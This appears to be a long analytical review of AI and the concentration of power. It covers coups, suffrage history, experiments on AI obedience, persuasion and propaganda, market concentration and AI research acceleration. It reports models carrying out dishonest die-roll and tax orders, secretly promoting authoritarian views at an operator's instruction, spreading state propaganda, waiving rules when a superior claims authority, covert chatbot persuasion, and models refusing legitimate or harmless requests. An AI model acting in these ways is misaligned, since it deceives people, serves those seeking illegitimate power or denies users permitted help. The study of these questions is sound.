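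Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still don't agree on whether a political resource curse exists. The evidence is strongest for a limited version, in which oil money since about 1980 has helped rulers who already faced weak checks stay in office. It gives little reason to think a windfall alone would end an established democracy. On this evidence, the "intelligence curse" is a plausible danger for autocracies but a more speculative one for countries like Norway.

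### Coups as a problem of coordination

A coup can fail even if most officers want it to succeed. Singh's *Seizing Power* explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The book draws on a data set of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

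Suppose a coup succeeds if 60 of an army's 100 units join it, and every commander wants to end up on the winning side. If the commanders all expect 80 units to join, they all join, but if they all expect 20, nobody does, even though the army's weapons and grievances are the same in both cases. That is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh explains that plotters usually claim to be in control before they are, because commanders who believe the claim will help make it true.

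Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, since generals have the authority and connections to convince others. In Moscow in 1991, the coup plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the belief that officers were deserting, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted their troops would obey.

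Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, broadly accepts this theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh examines in detail took place in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides considered divine, ordered the army to crush the rebellion. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases mostly show that expectations depend on more than a general's announcement, because an officer who thinks everyone else reveres the emperor or the constitution will expect a coup to fail.

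Past success rates for coups are a poor guide to how vulnerable a government is. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that about half of all attempts succeed because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of execution. If new technology made coups easier, plotters might try more often, and the danger to governments would grow even if half of the attempts still failed.

Rulers guard against coups by making it harder for officers to coordinate. They split the armed forces into rival organisations and give commands to relatives or members of their own ethnic group, a practice researchers call coup-proofing. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), uses data on security forces in 110 countries to show that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail. But creating a new force can provoke a coup by officers who expect to lose influence. Coup-proofing also weakens the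 army, because rulers choose commanders for loyalty over experience (Wikipedia, *Coup d'état*).

Democracies rely more on officers' professional norms and on the shared expectation that nobody will follow a plotter. Past stability can strengthen this expectation. In the formal model from *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers may refrain from rebelling against a government that has survived earlier coup attempts, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

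AI could affect whether coups succeed well before it replaced most soldiers. Suppose the plotters need 60 of the 100 units, and machines that obey them make up 50. They then need only 10 of the remaining 50, and commanders who know this have a strong reason to join quickly. If the machines instead refuse illegal orders, 41 such units would be enough to stop the coup, because the plotters could get at most 59. The result depends more on whom the machines obey than on how many there are. Machines that always follow the official chain of command would protect a president from a rebellious colonel, but they would also help a president who ignored the courts. They would also spare a ruler the usual choice between a loyal army and a competent one.

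### Soldiers, workers and the vote

Mass armies are the opposite case, because they made governments need more people. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and suffrage campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". Nearly all Swedish men gained the vote for the lower house in 1909. In Britain, about 40 per cent of men could not vote before the First World War. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21, to servicemen from 19 and to many women over 30.

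Workers sometimes won the vote by striking. In Belgium, a general strike in April 1893 led parliament within about a week to accept votes for all adult men, though richer and better educated men received extra votes. This resembles the mechanism in the argument from cooperation.

Other cases don't fit this pattern well. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, yet from 1849 to 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Many of the young women who had worked in British munitions factories still could not vote after the 1918 reform, because they were under 30.

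One rival explanation is fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites gave people the vote because a promise of higher wages or welfare was easy to break once the danger had passed. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat by revolutions in other countries, which a government's own reforms were unlikely to cause, and found that these revolutions made reform at home more likely. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of suffrage reforms around the world, also links votes for poorer men to unrest, but links votes for women more to parties looking for supporters.

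Automation would have a different effect under each explanation. If elites shared power because they needed soldiers and workers, replacing those people removes the reason to share it. If elites feared revolution, automated police and surveillance could remove that fear even while people still had jobs. But if parties extended the vote to win elections, automation changes little as long as elections stay competitive. All three motives probably played a part, and they are hard to separate because conscription, factories, trade unions and literacy spread in the same decades.

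The history of shrinking armies is more reassuring. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2014) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from those men. People can evidently keep rights after one of the reasons for granting them has gone, although both governments still needed these men as workers and taxpayers.

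### How far the comparisons apply to AI

A ruler with oil income can do without taxes but still needs soldiers and officials. In the late 1970s, the Shah of Iran had a large army and one of the world's biggest oil incomes. Oil workers went on strike in 1978, soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler whose AI could run the oil fields, the ministries and the police would not have been vulnerable to strikes and desertions in the same way. In this respect, AI may be more dangerous than the history of oil states suggests.

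In other respects, the comparison with oil may overstate the risk. Citizens can do little with crude oil, but they can use an AI model to study a government budget, translate a banned article or organise a campaign. AI income also goes first to companies, most of them private. Andersen and Ross found little sign of an oil curse while foreign companies kept much of the profit, and a clear one only after governments had taken control of it. If the same holds for AI, governments that nationalise AI companies, or come to live on taxes from them, would be more at risk than governments that only use AI. The companies' private owners would still hold economic power, which the oil studies barely cover.

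According to the oil studies, when oil production fell, governments needed their people again and many became more democratic. AI does not run out as oil does, so people who lost their leverage over governments to AI could not count on regaining it this way.

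## Experiments: whether people and models refuse, and how far AI persuades

Researchers can't test how the Iranian revolution would have gone if obedient machines had replaced the Shah's soldiers, but they have given people and AI models the same dishonest orders and compared how often each obeyed. They have also measured how well AI persuades, which matters because a leader who can change people's minds has less need to replace them with machines.

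### Orders to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw the same ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

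| Method of reporting | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

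Someone who writes rules for a program has to spell out the lie, such as telling it to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, but someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. Vague instructions may make it easier for the person in charge to be dishonest. For example, a minister who would never order officials to reject valid benefit claims might still tell an AI system to cut spending as far as it can.

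In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by doing what the instructions intended. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. But human agents obeyed 42 per cent of the orders to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

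Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26 per cent of the time and the machine 61 per cent. Both declared the full income 35 per cent of the time. The remaining 39 per cent of human agents partly complied by declaring some of the income.

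In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. The newest of these four models, Llama 3.3, dates from December 2024, so these rates may not hold for the models that people use in late 2026.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that false die-roll reports are dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest in every case. The three newer models kept cheating most of the time unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the ban again worked best, although milder messages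 in the same place also made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest.

A company that sells tax software could add such a ban to everything its customers type. The maker of a general assistant would find this much harder, because it would have to foresee every form of cheating and write a ban for each.

### How refusals add up

If a job needs only one person, a leader can usually get round a refusal by asking someone else. At an obedience rate of 42 per cent, the leader would have to ask 2.4 people on average. If the job needs ten people who decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 1 in 5,900. At the machine's rate of 93 per cent, ten independent agents would all obey 48 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one model would probably do so more often, because they tend to respond alike. So if these rates held outside the laboratory, replacing people with machines would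 make the most difference to plans that need many people.

Officials may refuse less often than the people in the experiment, who were strangers recruited online. Leaders choose their staff. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on past die-roll reports, they preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A leader who promotes people with the same preference could end up with officials who rarely refuse. Officials also risk their careers by refusing, whereas the agents in the experiment risked a small bonus.

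Other features of institutions make refusal stronger. Unlike the participants, a tax official can consult a colleague, call a union or leak the order to a newspaper. Köbis and colleagues point out that orders to machines may also leave more evidence than orders to people. That evidence would help any court or auditor that still worked. The experiments support one link in the argument from cooperation, that machines carry out some orders people would refuse. But they include no courts, elections or rival officials, so they cannot show how far an institution would weaken without those refusals.

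### Requests for power

People also ask AI models how to gain power or reduce someone else's, and a model that refuses acts as a small check on them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) measured how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused 576 such requests. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of those to reduce someone else's power without any gain to the user, and 23.6 per cent of those to take power from someone else. All 24 models showed the same ranking.

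Models refused much more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a society. In one request of the second kind, someone who has just finished a doctorate wants to become the sole licensing officer of a national research archive, a post that would replace a vote by all the archive's contributors.

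The models refused 41.3 per cent of requests to take power from a society, so most still got some help. But more refusals would not necessarily be better, because none of the requests mentions illegal means and applying for a powerful post is usually legitimate. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of 192 control requests that would shift nobody's power, such as requests for dark fiction, so some of their reluctance was general caution. But refusals of the control requests did not rise with the number of people involved, so the models do seem to respond to how many people would lose power.

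The most permissive model refused 1.0 per cent of power-shifting requests, and the strictest refused 35.1 per cent. These differences may matter more than the average, because a person refused by one model can paste the same request into another within seconds. It is harder for a general to replace an officer corps that refuses an order.

Models also treated countries differently, although the refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. They were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. When nobody would lose power, they slightly favoured American users. They showed no overall bias for or against China, but they were reluctant to help Chinese users take power from China's allies or from neutral countries. American and Chinese models were biased in the same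 direction, so developers do not appear to have favoured their own countries. The countries on China's side were poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions, and any of these traits could explain part of the pattern.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power-shifting request and rose by 43 per cent for the control requests. More capable models were more biased against agents that sought power. This bias might slow the transfer of power to automated systems, but Martorell and colleagues note that it also gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

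The measured refusal rates probably overstate how often the models would refuse a determined user. Each model received a single message, so the experiment did not measure what happens when someone rephrases a request or argues back. The models also answered with their reasoning switched off, and switching it on lowered refusals in a preliminary test of eight models. Another AI model judged which replies were refusals. On a sample of 60, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 88 per cent of the time, which is reasonable for a task on which the annotators often disagreed.

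Models may also be less careful when they act than when they give advice. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 scenarios in which they could act, ask the user for permission or information, or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. A refusal rate from a chat test could therefore overstate how often the same model would hold back as an automated official.

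### Instructions from operators and governments

The operator of an AI system has more control over it than an ordinary user, because the operator writes the system prompt. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models with a system prompt that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views, defined as submission to authority, support for harming people when an authority approves, and strict adherence to tradition. Fifteen models gave more authoritarian answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright. YandexGPT 5 answered much as before, and Einwiller and colleagues could not explain why.

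Without that prompt, authoritarian views appeared in fewer than 8 per cent of any model's answers to realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement. Models from authoritarian countries expressed them no more often than the others. For most models, the operator's instructions mattered more than the country of origin, so a government that wanted a slanted model might be able to instruct an existing one instead of training its own.

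Einwiller and colleagues had to correct many of their rates for mistakes by the AI judges. When the judges scored written answers to survey questions, they detected only 38 per cent of the authoritarian ones and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the rest. The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − 3%) / (38% − 3%)

If the judges flag 10 per cent of a model's answers, the estimated true rate is 20 per cent. Because the judges are such weak detectors, a small error in the flagged rate almost triples in the estimate. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a model's answers to them did not predict how it behaved on the realistic tasks. A procurement office that used a questionnaire to check a model's loyalty to democracy could easily be misled.

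Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested whether 17 models would write social media posts for state propaganda campaigns. They collected harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, leaving out any that a fact-check had rated true. They asked for posts in four ways, from a plain request to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. The integrity score is the share of replies that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. It ranged from 9.3 per cent for Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models often added invented, damaging details to the claim.

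A model can get a high score by avoiding politics altogether, so Quelle and colleagues repeated the test with harmless political claims and with factually grounded criticism of China. The table shows how often five of the models spread each kind of claim.

| Model | State propaganda | Harmless claims | Criticism of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
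| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was cautious about politics in general, which partly explains its high score. Other refusals protect a government from its critics. DeepSeek V4 Flash spread two thirds of the propaganda but less than a fifth of the criticism of China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer.

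Models' refusals can protect people in power even when nobody intended them to. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models from seven families declined 75 per cent of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They often refused even when they identified what was wrong with the rule. Such a model might refuse to help a dictator rig an election, but also refuse to help an opposition party get round an unlawful ban on its meetings.

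Models may also drop a rule when someone senior tells them to. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that compliance with a rule fell sharply when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption, or when a company's board had ordered cost cuts. An AI official that behaved this way would enforce the law on everyone except its superiors. Pochampally found that models follow explicit rules almost perfectly, so the problem may be how they handle conflicts between a rule and a person with authority.

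In the newer tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted both the authoritarian prompt and most of the propaganda, which shows that developers can build models that refuse. But one such model provides little protection while others comply. A propagandist can run Ministral 14B without anyone's permission because it is open-weight. Refusals by the strictest models would matter more for work that weaker models cannot do, such as planning a coup against a well-defended government. None of these experiments tested work that difficult.

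### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

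A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change in their views. GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much compute would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, so companies and governments that can afford bigger models gain only a small advantage in persuasion from their size. Post-training, which comes after a model has learned from large amounts of text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. This favours developers who know how to train a model for persuasion, whether or not they have the most chips.

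A cheaper method made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. The result shows that a group with modest computing power can build a persuasive system if it has data and paid access to a large company's model, but not that it could do so alone.

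Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was much more effective, but it made models less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use more information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims when told to invent information but became no more persuasive.

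AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

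The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A party or movement might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to argue with its opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so these results don't show that AI could persuade people to storm a parliament or officers to join a coup.

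### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. A company that wanted to influence its customers could not rely on them to bring up politics. If the chatbot brought it up, customers might notice, as users did in May 2025 when xAI's Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

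Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view.

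Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. Only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the treated group mentioned basic income, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the arguments, so rarity is not the full explanation. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much less convincing than several minutes of argument.

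Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. Their actual use did not fall during the eight weeks, so it is unclear how many customers a real company would lose. If a company biased its chatbot, independent auditors could also catch it by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time.

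These results suggest that the advantage of owning a popular chatbot is limited, but they don't rule it out. If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a company that secretly steered 10 million voters would gain about 100,000 votes. A campaign that used AI openly would need persuasive conversations with about 480,000 people to gain as many. The hidden persuasion could also have no effect or lose votes, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues and in prominent elections, where people's views are harder to change.

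Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could also train the model to persuade or have it draw facts from slanted sources. In late September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. People might begin to ask for political advice more often, which would give the owners of popular chatbots many more chances to influence voters without raising the subject themselves. Rival campaigns can also use persuasive AI, but they cannot choose how another company's chatbot answers a voter's question.

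## Market data: who controls chips, models and revenue

A chatbot's owner can sway many voters only if many voters use it, and an AI supplier can dictate terms only if its customers cannot switch to another. In 2026 many companies offer capable models, but three of them collect most of what businesses pay for access. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on suppliers with few competitors or none.

### Concentration from models to minerals

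Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent, of all firms in a market. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, a value equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500.

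Akimitsu put each layer of the AI supply chain on this scale, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
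| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Advanced packaging joins this memory to the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes leading-edge lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. For finished AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, about 86 per cent. That share alone puts the index at 7,396 (86²) or more.

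Some of these figures are rough. The model figure comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. Cloud revenue is used as a proxy for computing capacity, but it includes non-AI spending and leaves out companies that run AI on their own chips. The gallium figure is by country, not by firm. Still, the gaps between the layers are so large that better data would probably not change the pattern.

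Suppliers of the raw materials for chips have mostly the power to stop other companies' production. The most concentrated suppliers do not necessarily have the most power over prices, because an input that makes up little of a product's cost has little effect on that cost. If gallium made up 0.01 per cent of a chip's cost (an invented figure), a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.09 per cent. But a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make the chip without it. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

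So far the chokepoints are spread across several countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and China refines the gallium. Anyone who cut off customers would lose sales and might lose access to another supplier's product in return. This makes it harder for one actor to control the whole chain, but it also means the chain can break in several places. The risk of extreme concentration would grow if one state gained control of several chokepoints.

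### How the boundary of the market changes the result

Akimitsu's conclusion that the model layer is the least concentrated part of the chain depends heavily on what one counts. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, estimates what companies pay to use models through APIs, which let a company's own software send requests to a model. In 2025, Anthropic received 40 per cent of that money, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, a combined 88 per cent.

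If three firms hold 88 per cent between them, the index is lowest when their shares are equal:

3 × (88 / 3)² ≈ 2,580

So the market was highly concentrated however the three companies divided it. With their actual shares of 40, 27 and 21 per cent, the index was at least 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. By September 2026 Anthropic had 55 per cent, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent, which raised the minimum to 4,067, close to the figure for high-bandwidth memory.

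Menlo Ventures is an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic (财联社, *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司*, 2026), so it gains if other investors believe that Anthropic is winning. The evidence is also thin for such large claims. Pollsters questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers responsible for a little over $4 billion of AI spending, while Menlo Ventures estimates the worldwide total at $177 billion.

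These weaknesses make the ranking of firms more doubtful than the finding that the market is concentrated. The index exceeds 1,800 whenever three firms together hold more than about 73.5 per cent of the market, so the market would still count as concentrated even if the 2026 estimate of 95 per cent were 20 points too high.

Market shares vary with how the market is defined. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies together receive 70 per cent of business spending on AI coding tools. The total matches Menlo Ventures' own estimate, so the report probably relies on the same evidence. A separate survey, described in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), covered the platforms companies mainly use to build AI agents. Of the 162 companies that named one, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per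 cent Google and only 11 per cent Anthropic.

| What is counted | Shares | HHI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Many small shares | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Largest 19% | at least 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| All business spending on using AI, 2026 | Three companies, 69% together | at least 1,587 | Menlo Ventures |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | 33%, 24%, 11% | at least 1,770 | Marshall |
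| Business spending on coding tools, 2026 | Two companies, 70% together | at least 2,450 | Rojas |
| Business spending through APIs, 2026 | 55%, 31%, 9% | at least 4,067 | Menlo Ventures |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | Mostly the US and China | about 5,539 | Akimitsu |

The figures for OpenRouter and for API spending can both be right. A company that buys directly from OpenAI does not appear in OpenRouter's data, and OpenRouter's customers seem to use open models more than other businesses do. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter in July, while Menlo Ventures puts open models from all countries at 19 per cent of use among businesses in general. Counting use also gives a cheap request the same weight as an expensive one of equal length. Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July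 even though it charges more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

The relevant boundary depends on the kind of power at issue. Spending is the better measure for the loop between revenue and compute, because revenue pays for the next model. How much customers use a supplier and how easily they could leave matter more for dependence on that supplier. The count by country matters for what governments could do with the companies under their authority. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023, though the 2026 value is based on only 23 models released by July.

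### Whether a research lead grows

The most direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use.

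METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI ability. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of this acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was before October 2025.

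Both numbers could easily be wrong. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The estimate mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, which may be easier to improve on than managing a project or judging a research idea. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes rivals could still copy a good deal of what gives it an advantage.

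Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident more compute does not explain the acceleration in AI development, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But a laboratory may not notice a bottleneck until it reaches one, and the fact that the pace has doubled does not establish that it will double again.

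The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. A less dramatic explanation of the same data is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training reasoning models a year later.

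This suggestion partly fits METR's findings, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The main disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, which outsiders can't determine while the best evidence is secret.

Either way, METR studied one company, and a company can speed up without gaining on its rivals. The lead has changed hands over the last two years. OpenAI accelerated past its competitors, and Anthropic later accelerated and caught up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026. Google's best model was closer to the top than at any time since February. If early leads reliably compounded, the company in front at the end of 2024 should have pulled away by now. However, a loop gain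 that has only recently risen above 1 would not yet show up in these rankings.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what a leading company can charge, and their lag behind closed models shows how long a leader can use an advantage alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights.

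| Open-weight model | Year of release | Delay at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases show no steady trend. Measuring the delay on release day also makes open-weight models look a little closer than they usually are, because the delay then grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

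Models released years apart are hard to compare. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of tests for every model, because each test reflects the period in which it was made. They also argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the practical gap between open and closed models has narrowed more than the lag in days suggests.

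Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the gap in ability grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the two by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. The growth model of two rivals produced the same pattern.

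Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also estimates that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, because copying the leading models gets open models close to them but isn't enough on its own to overtake them.

The delay is longer for some dangerous abilities. The best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A government or company with exclusive access to a much better hacking system for half a year could do a lot of harm, even if everyone else got an equally good one afterward.

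### Who pays for the compute

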